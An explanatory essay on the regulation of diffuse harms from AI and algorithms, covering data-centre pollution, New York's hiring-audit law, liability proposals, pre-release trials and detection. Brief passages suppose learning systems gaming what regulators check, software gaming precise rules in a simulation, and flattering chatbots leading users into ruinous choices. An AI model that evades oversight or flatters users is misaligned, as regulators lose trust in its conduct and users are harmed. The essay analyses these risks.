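Most data centres take their power from the grid, so the pollution they cause comes from power plants that may be hundreds of miles away. *The Unpaid Toll* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2024) estimates the health effects of this pollution in the United States. It starts with the electricity that data centres use in each region and the pollutants that the region's power plants emit per unit of electricity. It then uses an EPA model to estimate how the pollutants spread from county to county, how many more deaths, asthma attacks and lost working days would follow, and what these would cost. The paper concludes that the cost could exceed $20bn a year by 2030.

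The total depends on how fast data centres grow and on the value placed on a human life, since early deaths account for most of the cost. The EPA model is also simplified and meant for quick comparisons. But the main dispute is over how much pollution to attribute to each data centre. Han and colleagues use the average pollution of its regional grid, while technology companies object that this ignores the clean power they pay for. The objection is partly reasonable where a contract leads to a new wind farm that displaces a nearby coal plant. It is weaker where the wind farm is in another region, because the air is no cleaner for people near the plants that actually supply the data centre.

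xAI's permanent gas turbines at Southaven could emit more than 6 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, according to Floodlight's *Mississippi regulators greenlight xAI’s Southaven power plant despite strong public opposition*, which took the figure from xAI's permit application. In 2023 the EPA estimated that a tonne of carbon dioxide does about $190 of damage. By that estimate, the plant would do roughly $1bn of climate damage a year, or about 13 cents for each person on Earth. The current American administration has rejected such estimates, and economists disagree widely about the right figure. At a quarter of the EPA's estimate, the damage would still be about $250m a year.

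Companies' disclosures depend on the same choice of accounting. In its environmental report for 2024, Google says that its data centres used 27 per cent more electricity than the year before, while their energy emissions fell by 12 per cent after counting its purchases of clean power. Its total emissions were still 51 per cent above their 2019 level. Microsoft reported that its emissions had risen by about 23 per cent since 2020. Both companies report mainly on carbon and water, and much less on the pollutants that damage lungs. Han and colleagues want companies to report those pollutants in a standard form too, so that people could compare data centres by their effect on health.

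### Routes that save fuel

Google also changed one of its own systems to reduce emissions, though no law required it. Google Maps used to recommend the fastest route. In October 2021 it began offering American drivers the route that should burn the least fuel, based on hills, traffic and, later, the type of engine. If that route takes about as long as the fastest one, the app selects it automatically. Otherwise it shows both and lets the driver choose.

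In simplified form, the app now minimises

minutes + λ × litres of fuel

instead of minutes alone. Suppose one route takes 20 minutes and burns 1.5 litres, and another takes 21 minutes and burns 1.3. With λ at 10 minutes per litre, they score 35 and 34, so the app picks the slower one, and the driver saves a fifth of a litre for an extra minute.

Google estimates that the feature had avoided more than 2.9 million tonnes of greenhouse gas emissions by the end of 2023. It calculated this from modelled fuel use rather than actual fuel purchases, and some drivers would have taken the economical route anyway. If the figure is right, drivers saved about 325 million gallons of petrol, worth $1.1bn at $3.50 a gallon.

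L was small because the drivers who put up with the extra minute also saved on fuel, so few of them had a reason to switch to another app. The change was worthwhile for Google without a fine, and it brought some good publicity. Google also limited the risk by letting drivers refuse any route that was noticeably slower.

Navigation app companies have been slower to act when the benefit would go to people who don't use the apps. In January 2018, Leonia, New Jersey, closed about 60 streets to outsiders at rush hour because apps were sending commuters through them to avoid traffic on the way to New York. Keeping cars off those streets would have made the apps' users late for work.

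## New York City's hiring algorithm law and the limits of compliance

Employers use learning systems to rank or filter job applicants, often before anyone has read the application. A system that learns from past hiring can learn to favour some groups over others. Rejected applicants usually see only the rejection, so this bias is harder for them to detect than the cars on Leonia's streets were for its residents. In July 2023 New York City began enforcing Local Law 144, which requires employers to have this software tested for bias and to publish the results. It was the first law of its kind in the world, according to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded.

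### What the law requires

An employer may use an "automated employment decision tool" for a job in the city only if an independent auditor has tested the tool within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice that it will use the tool. The auditor may not work for the employer or the software vendor, or have a financial interest in either. But the city keeps no list of approved auditors, so employers and vendors choose and pay their own.

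The auditor compares applicants by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who go through to the next stage, and

impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest selection rate of any group

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) gives an example in which software screens résumés. These are four of its groups:

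| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 797 | 412 | 51.7% | 1.00 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 408 | 204 | 50.0% | 0.97 |
| Asian | 616 | 302 | 49.0% | 0.95 |
| Black | 390 | 170 | 43.6% | 0.84 |

Under the four-fifths rule of thumb, American regulators treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 uses the ratio but sets no minimum. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers for employers, confirms that the law requires no particular action after a bad result, though other laws against discrimination still apply. In another of the department's examples, software scores applicants for "culture fit", and Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33. Under Local Law 144, the employer could publish that figure and keep using the software.

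When software gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. This measure can miss a large difference between groups among the top candidates. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers and 18 of them are men, then 18 per cent of the men and 2 per cent of the women get an interview. The ratio would be 0.11 if it were calculated from interviews.

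The ratios are also unstable for small groups. In the résumé example, 7 of 17 Native American women advance, a selection rate 0.79 times that of white men, the group with the highest rate. One more success would have raised the ratio to 0.90. An auditor may omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, as these women do, but must still publish the group's size and selection rate. Omitting these ratios is statistically sensible, but it gives the smallest minorities the least information.

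### How an employer can decide that it is outside the law

The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" the employer's own judgement. DCWP considers this test met only when the employer relies on the tool's score, ranking or label alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion drawn from other evidence.

An employer that gives a software score 51 per cent of the weight in choosing whom to interview, and a recruiter's opinion 49 per cent, needs an audit. If it gives them 50 per cent each and never lets the score overrule the recruiter, it doesn't, although nearly all the same people would get interviews. Few recruiters work with explicit weights, so in practice whether an employer needs an audit depends largely on how it describes its own process.

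Software that searches a bank of résumés for people to contact falls outside the law and needs no audit, because those people have not applied for a specific job. The law also puts no duty on the vendor, which trains the software and is in the best position to change it. *Null Compliance* explains that the city has power over employers within its borders but not over software companies based elsewhere.

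### A search for the audits

*Null Compliance* measured how many employers had published an audit. In autumn 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might, spending up to half an hour on each. After checking the results and writing to the employers, the researchers had found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, and other employers may behave differently.

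The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such software, or may have decided that their use of it fell outside the definition. Others may have been waiting for an auditor, or may have posted the report where the students could not find it. An outsider cannot tell these cases apart from a breach, which the researchers call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York.

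The published audit results probably look good partly because employers withhold bad ones. Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, the four-fifths rule's threshold, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fail that rule. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a tool that the law covered and then chose not to post the results. One employer had taken down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may have done so because it stopped using the tool.

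An employer with a bad audit result has a financial reason not to publish it. The penalty is $500 to $1,500 a day for each violation, so one continuing violation costs at most $547,500 a year. (The law doesn't specify whether a violation is a tool, a job advertisement or an applicant, so the maximum could be much higher.) Suppose that publishing a poor ratio would raise the chance of losing a $10m discrimination case from 2 to 10 per cent. Publishing would then cost the employer $800,000 on average. Paying the penalty for a year would cost less than that even if the city were certain to detect the violation, and detection was far from certain.

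Gerchick et al. (2025) collected every audit report they knew to be public by early November 2024, sixteen months after enforcement began, and found only 44.

### How the city enforced it

DCWP relied on complaints. It asks complainants for the name and type of the tool, which someone who applied through a web form has little way of knowing. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), the department's head at the time told the City Council that the department had received few complaints about the law. She also said that it had no expertise in artificial intelligence or discrimination, that the previous administration had given it no new resources for the task, and that it was taking an "education-first approach".

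In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called the first two years of enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, and 75 per cent of the calls never reached DCWP. The small number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers were obeying the law.

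DCWP had also reviewed 32 published bias audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems, some of which might not be breaches. They attributed the gap partly to the department's failure to use its own enforcement workbook or consult the city's technology office. Both reviews covered only employers that had published audits, whose faults were the easiest to find, so an employer that published nothing had less to fear from this kind of review.

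The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train its staff and, where appropriate, interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools. The demonstrations could matter most, because an official who watches a recruiter use a score can judge whether the employer is right to call itself exempt.

Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over DCWP in January 2026 under Mayor Zohran Mamdani. The administration first focused on hidden fees and subscriptions that are hard to cancel, according to Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026). By the autumn, Levine had set out an AI strategy that emphasised enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*.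 In November, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reported that the department had more money, more staff and a new research division, and advised companies to list their automated hiring tools.

The extra staff and money for enforcement are real, although law firms that sell compliance advice have a reason to stress the danger. The added resources should make DCWP more likely to catch an employer that publishes a defective audit or none at all, but Local Law 144 still doesn't allow DCWP to penalise an employer for a low impact ratio.

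### What a rejected applicant cannot see

In the résumé example, the software rejects 220 of the 390 Black applicants. At the rate for white applicants, it would have selected about 202 of them instead of 170. So if the two groups were equally qualified, about 32 of the 220 lost their chance because of the difference in selection rates, and nobody can say which 32. All 220 get the same email. The ratio of the two rates, 0.84, is above four-fifths, so it would not attract attention under the four-fifths rule either.

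Derek Mobley had applied for so many jobs that he could notice a pattern in his rejections, which someone rejected once or twice could not have done. In 2023 he sued Workday, whose software many employers use to handle applications. Mobley is Black, over 40 and disabled, and says the software discriminated against him on all three grounds (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says it blocked him from more than 100 jobs before the employers had considered him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, 2026).

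Workday denies that its software discriminates and says that its customers make the hiring decisions. In June 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss claims against the company (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*), including claims of disability discrimination and breaches of California employment law (Sunil, 2026, *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software*). Workday, which is based in California, had argued that the state's civil rights laws did not apply. The judge called the argument "odd" and said it would instead expose the company to the laws of every other state and country (Law360, *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*).

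A lawsuit that survives such motions can proceed to discovery, in which each side can compel the other to hand over documents and data. Mobley's lawyers could ask for Workday's internal tests, its training data and the results for applicants across many employers. A bias auditor in New York has no comparable power. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules let the auditor decide how to examine the software and what evidence to collect. Usually neither the auditor nor the employer has direct access to the vendor's model and training data. The required calculations also leave out age and disability, so a tool could have perfect ratios and still reject every applicant over 40.

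Discovery also has drawbacks. More than three years after Mobley sued, the court was still deciding which of his claims could go ahead. Judges often let companies keep confidential what they hand over, and a settlement could leave the public with no findings. A published audit is a weaker test, but a candidate can read it before applying.

### A precise rule shows where the edge is

The weighting test in New York's definition is clear, but an employer can avoid meeting it without changing much about how it hires. Scammers on Facebook had similar leeway, since most of the examples on the Singapore police's list broke the spirit of Meta's rules but not the letter. Clear rules help firms that want to obey, but they also let other firms see how little they need to do.

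*When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) simulates 80 firms under a law that sets a limit of 0.58 on each firm's level of risky conduct. In each of 240 rounds, a firm picks one of seven strategies, which range from doing more than the law requires to openly breaking it. The firms learn by trial and error through Q-learning, like the pricing programs described earlier, and also copy profitable rivals. The paper measures clustering as the share of firms at or just below the limit, between 0.535 and 0.58. It runs the simulation 30 times for each of five kinds of regulation, with a different random seed each time.

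| Regulation | Firms just inside the limit | Firms over the limit | Harm to consumers (index) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague rule that never changes | 0.367 | 0.223 | 0.175 |
| Machine-readable rule that never changes | 0.411 | 0.271 | 0.202 |
| Machine-readable rule, adjusted when harm or clustering rises | 0.409 | 0.224 | 0.194 |
| Machine-readable rule, adjusted by a learning regulator | 0.382 | 0.185 | 0.183 |
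| Machine-readable rule, adjusted, with random audits and checks on outcomes | 0.380 | 0.211 | 0.177 |

Software can apply a machine-readable rule directly, so a firm can find out exactly how it measures up against the rule. When the vague rule became machine-readable, clustering rose from 0.367 to 0.411 and harm from 0.175 to 0.202. Part of that harm came from firms that broke the rule outright, since their share rose too. Adjusting the rule helped a little, but many firms moved to the new edge. The learning regulator did better, but it changed its rules more than twelve times as much as the ordinary adjusting regulator.

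The last design brought harm back down to 0.177 with the same expected number of audits. It lets the regulator step in when there are signs of actual harm, even if a firm is within the limit. In a smaller set of runs, removing this check raised harm from 0.177 to 0.197, while removing the random element in the audits raised it only to 0.179.

These results depend on payoffs that He chose. Ordinary compliance costs a firm 0.145 and has a harm level of 0.060, while staying barely inside the limit costs 0.042 and has a harm level of 0.165, so firms predictably drift towards the limit once they can find it. He also assumed that machine-readable rules let firms copy each other and adjust faster. When the rule became easier to measure without these other changes, clustering was 0.376 and harm was 0.179, close to the results for the vague rule. He presents the simulation as a demonstration that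 the mechanism can work, not as an estimate of how real firms behave, and does not conclude that regulators should keep rules vague.

Precise rules do not always invite evasion. Taiwan's rule on advertisers is precise and easy to check, and the simplest way for a platform to obey it is to verify the advertiser, as the government wants. But in New York, the simplest way for an employer to satisfy the law may be to say that the recruiter's opinion counts as much as the score.

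With a passing score of 0.8, employers could no longer publish a ratio of 0.33 and continue as before. But some would aim for 0.81, and in a small group a single extra interview can be enough to reach it. The outcome check in He's simulation suggests a different use of the ratio. A low ratio, or a sudden change in it, could lead DCWP to inspect the tool without automatically making the employer liable. The city would also need to see the ratios that employers now keep to themselves.

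### What compliance leaves behind

Supporters of compliance rules can fairly reply that a weak first law often makes a stronger one possible. To obey Local Law 144, an employer has to find out which hiring tools it uses and collect data on whom they select. DLA Piper advises employers to keep an inventory of tools, the results of every audit and a record of notices to candidates. Employers need staff to do that work, and those staff then have a reason to ask vendors awkward questions before the next contract. The Comptroller's staff found the 17 potential problems only because employers had posted 32 reports online under the law.

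Auditors have also gained experience from the law. The audit firm Eticas built software to automate the required calculations and found weaknesses in the law's data requirements and impact ratios. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe these findings in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* to help other cities and states.

An employer that has already built a compliance process can also adapt it when other governments pass their own rules. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) recommends managing hiring tools this way as state and local oversight grows. If a state later set a passing score, employers with several years of selection data could apply it much sooner than those with none. This is a reasonable argument for keeping the law and improving it. It is weaker for employers that decided they were exempt, because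 they may have neither the process nor the data.

DLA Piper also suggests having outside lawyers carry out a "privileged review" of existing bias audits. Legal privilege can prevent a plaintiff from obtaining the lawyers' advice, but not the underlying hiring data. This makes it safer for an employer to look for faults, which weakens one reason firms have not to study their own systems. But if the lawyers find a fault and the employer decides not to fix it, the rejected applicants are unlikely to find out.

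## Proposals to make developers pay for harm that is hard to trace

New York made employers test their hiring software but let them keep using it whatever the test found. Economists and lawyers have proposed stricter rules. Some proposals would raise the penalty, F, in the firm's decision rule, L < pF + R, and others would raise the probability of detection, p. The most ambitious would no longer let the firm decide whether to release a system.

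### A trial before release

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, model a developer that has built an AI system whose effect on society nobody yet knows. The developer chooses how many people get the system at first, then uses what it learns from them to decide whether to sell it to everyone or withdraw it.

In an invented example, ten million people would each pay $50 a year for a system, for ten years. There is an 80 per cent chance that it harms nobody, and a 20 per cent chance that each user causes $500 of harm a year, spread over the whole population. The expected harm is $100 per user a year, twice what the system is worth to each user. A one-year trial on 100,000 people has a 95 per cent chance of showing whether the system is harmful, and a trial on 2 million has a 97 per cent chance. Releasing the system to everyone for a year would show this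 for certain. If a trial reveals nothing, the system does not go on sale.

| Choice | Developer's expected revenue | Society's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Sell to everyone for ten years | $5.00bn | −$5.00bn |
| Sell to everyone, withdraw after a year if harmful | $4.10bn | $3.10bn |
| Trial on 2 million people first | $3.59bn | $3.39bn |
| Trial on 100,000 people first | $3.43bn | $3.42bn |

Society's gain is what the system is worth to its users minus the harm. A developer that pays for none of the harm prefers the first row, which is the worst for everyone else. In the model, the developer also suffers from the harm like any other member of the public, but this has little effect on its choice here, because it would lead the developer to hold a trial only if the expected harm exceeded $500m per user.

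Developers also run trials that are too large. The larger trial has 1.9 million more participants, who pay the developer $95m. Once expected harm is counted, including them creates a net loss to society of $95m, while the extra two percentage points of certainty are worth only $72m. Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that developers test too rarely and, when they do test, on too many people.

Some firms hold back voluntarily, as Anthropic did in April 2026 when it restricted the release of its Claude Mythos model. The model was very good at finding security holes in software, so the danger was obvious and the company's reputation was at stake.

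If the developer had to pay for all the harm, its profit would equal society's gain, and it would choose the smaller trial. But this works only if the developer can pay. In the harmful case, selling to everyone brings in $500m in the first year and does $5bn of damage. Because the model limits liability to revenue, the developer at worst earns nothing that year, so it releases the system to everyone at once.

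Full liability also fails when the developer is too optimistic. A developer that puts the chance of harm at 2 per cent expects to pay only $10 per user, so it skips the trial. Even if it withdraws the system as soon as the harm appears, the expected loss to society is $315m compared with running the smaller trial. A tax set in advance could correct for this, but the regulator would have to know how optimistic the developer was, and the developer would pay less tax if it overstated its estimate of the risk.

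Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommend that the regulator cap the size of the trial, then allow or forbid general sale depending on the results. Because the developer cannot sell more than the cap allows, its optimism no longer matters. In their model, this produces the best possible outcome without any liability.

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier version of the paper (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023), found that regulatory approval was not enough in a model where the developer also chose how novel to make the system. Suppose a less novel design earns $50 per user and does $10 of harm, while a more novel one earns $60 and does $55. A regulator that approves any system whose benefits exceed its harm would approve both. The developer would then build the more novel one, and society would gain $5 per user instead of $40. If the developer had to pay for the harm, it would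 keep $40 from the less novel design and $5 from the more novel one, so it would build the less novel one.

The earlier version recommended combining compulsory trials with liability, which came close to the best outcome even when liability was limited. The later version can omit liability because it assumes the system has already been built. Real developers decide what to build, so the earlier recommendation seems safer to follow.

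### What a trial would have to reveal

To use either scheme, a regulator must measure harm to people outside the trial, put a money value on it and compare it with the benefits. The model also assumes that harm grows in proportion to the number of users, so that a small trial can be used to predict the harm from a full release. But in German towns with two petrol stations, margins rose only when both had adopted pricing software, so a trial at one station in each town would have found no increase. A trial can also miss rare harms, such as a serious mistake that a flattering chatbot encourages.

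The results also depend on Guerreiro and colleagues' choice to judge every policy by the regulator's beliefs. A regulator that is too pessimistic would keep useful systems off the market, but the model would not count this as a loss. They accept that liability works better when developers know much more than regulators do and courts can collect the damages.

A trial is also less useful if nobody can reverse the release that follows. When a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), anyone can copy them, and the developer cannot get the copies back.

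Financial regulators have used limited trials, known as regulatory sandboxes, since Britain introduced them in 2015. More than 50 regulators have adopted sandboxes, and the European Union's AI Act also provides for them. Research on the British scheme found that firms raised about 15 per cent more capital after joining, which shows that investors liked the scheme but does not show that it prevented harm.

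### Damages for the cases nobody brings

The H/p rule from the first section raises F instead, by dividing the harm by the chance of detection. *Remedies for Robots* (Lemley and Casey, 2019) considers how such remedies would apply to machines. Shame or habit may stop a person from breaking the law even when breaking it would be profitable. A machine built to maximise profit treats damages as just another cost, so if courts ignore undetected cases when they set damages, the cost it acts on will be lower than the harm it causes.

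If engineers enter that price into a learning system as the expected penalty, pF, halving the chance of detection lowers it as much as halving the harm. The system could then learn to concentrate on what regulators are likely to check, as Meta's staff did in Japan. A charge on the harm itself would avoid this, but only if someone can measure the harm.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed strict liability for advanced AI, which would make developers pay for harm even if they had been careful, and punitive damages even without malice or recklessness. His main concern is disasters too large for any company to pay for. Because a court could not collect enough after such a disaster, it would impose punitive damages after a smaller accident that exposed the same danger.

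Suppose a weakness in a system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1tn disaster, an expected cost of $100m, and a 1 in 100 chance of causing a $5m accident. If courts would award punitive damages of $10bn after the small accident, the developer would expect to pay the full $100m, provided that it had $10bn.

American constitutional law restricts how far courts can scale up punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be acceptable. A punitive award of nine times $5m in compensation would be $45m, or an expected payment of $450,000 if the firm has a 1 in 100 chance of having to pay. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the court added that a jury may not punish a defendant for harming people who are not part of the case. That is a serious problem for diffuse harm, because scaled-up damages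 are meant to cover the victims who never sued. Legislatures have more freedom than courts because they can set civil penalties for each violation, as New Mexico did.

A damages multiplier has no effect unless somebody wins a case, and victims of a diffuse harm can all be unable to prove their claims even when the overall harm is certain. Suppose that 1,000 users of a chatbot would make a ruinous investment in any given year, and the chatbot's flattery raises the number to 1,400. The probability that flattery caused any one of these investments is 400 in 1,400, or 29 per cent. A civil court normally requires more than 50 per cent, so all 1,400 users would lose their cases and the company would pay nothing for the 400 additional losses. Courts could instead award each user 29 per cent of their loss, which would make the company pay the right total. They seldom do this, and they would first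 need to know how many users make such investments with and without the flattery.

### Carelessness or harm as the test

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan defends ordinary negligence law against strict liability. Under negligence, a developer pays for harm only if it failed to take reasonable care. His main reason is that general-purpose models bring large benefits to people who don't pay for them. Strict liability charges the developer for all the harm without crediting it for those benefits.

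He gives the example of a user who asks about safe doses of a common medicine. Suppose answering such questions prevents 20 poisonings a year and enables 2, each poisoning costs $1m, and the answers earn the developer $100,000. Under strict liability, the developer would pay $2m for the 2 poisonings, so it would train the model to refuse, and the 20 poisonings that the answers would have prevented would happen. Under negligence, the developer would owe nothing, because giving the answers is reasonable.

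Weil responds that governments should subsidise the benefits directly. Ramakrishnan points out that a general subsidy would not help, because a developer with a $50m grant would still lose $1.9m by answering the questions about medicine. The subsidy would have to reward particular answers, and he doubts that any government could run such a scheme.

Others think even negligence liability goes too far. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who has founded several AI companies, argues that the law should impose liability for applications but not for the underlying models. He compares a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb. The company that builds the application knows more about how people will use it. Ramakrishnan agrees that if a university carelessly adapts a model to diagnose rare diseases, the original developer should not normally pay for a wrong diagnosis,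 but he rejects a complete exemption. If a fault in one model affects a thousand applications, it is much cheaper for the developer to fix it once than for a thousand companies to find it separately.

Ramakrishnan's argument is strongest for systems such as medical chatbots, which give users and other people a great deal of benefit that the developer cannot charge for. It is weaker for software that helps petrol stations raise prices or scammers find victims, because there is little benefit to other people to protect.

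Negligence law also rarely covers purely financial loss, so a consumer defrauded by a badly trained sales model might have no claim against the developer. To close this gap, Ramakrishnan would require developers to take care not to release models that do things that would be crimes or intentional wrongs if a person did them. He would also let a jury find a developer careless because its model had clearly malfunctioned, even without evidence from inside the company. Both changes would raise p, but only for victims who know what the model did to them.

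He concedes that liability of any kind discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks. Because society relies on them to discover these risks, he calls liability alone "in certain respects perverse" and says regulation before release is urgently needed.

### How a weak rule can reduce safety

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses a game to describe a further problem with Ng's preference for regulating applications. A "generalist" firm builds a general-purpose model and a "specialist" firm adapts it for one use. The regulator first announces a minimum level of safety for one or both firms, and the firms agree how to split the revenue. The generalist then chooses how safe to make the model, and the specialist can make it safer.

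In the simplest case, revenue equals the final level of safety, and each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If the firms split the revenue equally, the results are as follows.

| Minimum required | Generalist adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.4 from the specialist | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
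| 0.5 from the generalist, 1.0 from the specialist | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Without a rule, the generalist does some of the safety work itself, because the specialist alone would add only 0.25. A minimum of 0.4 forces the specialist to do more, so the generalist does nothing, and the finished product is less safe than it was before the rule. If the two firms split the revenue equally, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 has this effect. Laufer and colleagues prove that for any split that gives both firms a share, some weak rule on the specialist will make the product less safe.

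The last row shows that strict rules on both firms can make both richer. Each firm would like the other to add more safety but can't trust it to do so, because a firm pays the whole cost of its own effort and gets only half the revenue. A law binds both firms to provide the extra safety.

All of this depends on customers paying more for a safer product, as a bank might for secure code. When the harm falls on strangers, customers pay little to prevent it, so the generalist would do little about it even without a rule, and a weak rule would displace less voluntary effort. By the same reasoning, the firms would gain much less from a strict rule, so they would be more likely to oppose it.

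### What insurers can price

Insurance turns an uncertain penalty into a yearly bill. Suppose an insurer expects $3m a year in claims against a company's AI sales agents, and a filter would cut that to $1m. If the insurer can check that the filter works, it can lower the premium by about $2m, and the company will install the filter if it costs less than that. American boiler insurers did much the same in the nineteenth century, inspecting the boilers they covered and refusing to insure dangerous ones.

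But insurers estimate the cost of a risk from past claims, and a harm that nobody records produces no claims. In the first section's example, the $20m constraint would save an insurer only about $2m in claims, so no insurer could offer a discount large enough to cover the constraint's cost.

AI is also hard to insure for reasons unrelated to diffuse harm. Insurers rely on accidents happening separately, while a flaw in a popular model could bring thousands of claims at once. Ramakrishnan adds that a general-purpose model has so many uses that its developer cannot foresee all the ways it might cause injury. Guerreiro and colleagues note that major insurers have tried to exclude AI from their corporate policies. An exclusion leaves a rich company to cover its own losses, which may make it more careful, but it does little to deter a start-up with few assets. If a government required insurance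 that no insurer would sell, the requirement would amount to a ban.

### Raising the chance of detection

American state legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and passed almost 150, according to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026). A few of the new laws make it easier to detect harm or win a case. In California, defendants can no longer avoid liability by arguing that an AI system acted on its own. Another California law lets people sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots and sets minimum damages of $1,000 per violation, which gives someone with a small loss a reason to go to court.

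California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The penalty can reach $1m per violation. New York has passed a similar law. These duties help with sudden, serious events. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1bn of damage, in a single incident. A chatbot that gave slightly bad advice to millions of people could do more than $1bn of damage in total without any incident to report.

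Reporting duties work best when there is a clear event. Since 2021 the American road safety regulator has required companies to report crashes involving automated cars. In 2023 a car operated by Cruise, a self-driving taxi company, dragged a pedestrian. Cruise left the dragging out of its reports and later agreed to pay a $1.5m penalty. The regulator could discover the omission because there was a victim and a video.

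Employees are often the best source of information about harm without a clear event. Most of what the public knows about Meta's scam revenue and Facebook's neglect of poorer countries comes from internal documents. There is good evidence that rewards encourage people to come forward. In a 2010 study of large American corporate frauds, Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that employees had exposed 41 per cent of the cases in health care, where whistleblowers can claim a share of the money the government recovers, compared with 14 per cent in other industries.

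California's AI law protects certain employees from retaliation but does not reward them for reporting. It covers staff whose job is to manage the risk of critical incidents, and mainly protects reports of catastrophic danger or breaches of the law itself. The law would give little help to an engineer who discovered that a lawful pricing program was costing each customer a few dollars.

Outside researchers can find harms that no employee has noticed. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published tests of three companies' software for identifying a person's sex from a photograph, and named the companies. The software made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the tests the following year, all three companies had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7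 to 30.4 percentage points. Two companies that the first study had not named had error rates of 31 and 23 per cent for the same group. No law required the improvement, so publicity probably caused most of it, by raising both p and R.

Those researchers needed only photographs and an ordinary customer's access to the software. To study how a feed ranks posts, they would need the platform's own records. The European Union's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers demand such data from the largest platforms when they study risks to society. That right took effect only in October 2025, so it is too early to say whether it has made any system less harmful. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120m, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

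### Taxing what can be counted

If nobody can measure a harm, a government can still tax something that usually accompanies it. Taiwan's fines are similar because they apply when an identity check is missing, whether or not anyone has lost money. A country could instead charge platforms 20 cents for every dollar they earn from unverified advertisers. This would raise the cost of leaving advertisers unverified without requiring anyone to prove fraud. The charge would also apply to revenue from honest advertisers who had not yet been checked, but only until they proved who they were.

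Sweden has run a successful scheme of this kind for air pollution since 1992. It charges plants with large boilers and turbines for each kilogram of nitrogen oxides they emit, and returns the money to them in proportion to the energy they produce. Nobody has to trace a case of asthma to a particular plant. A plant that emits less than average for the energy it produces gets back more than it pays, and emissions per unit of energy fell by about half in the first fifteen years.

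Nitrogen oxides are a good thing to tax because they are themselves harmful to lungs, so a plant can't easily cut its emissions without also cutting the damage. A tax on the minutes people spend on a platform would work much less well, because a learning system could keep revenue up by making each minute more provocative. It would find such a substitute sooner than a factory manager would, since it tries thousands of variations and keeps whichever earns the most after tax.
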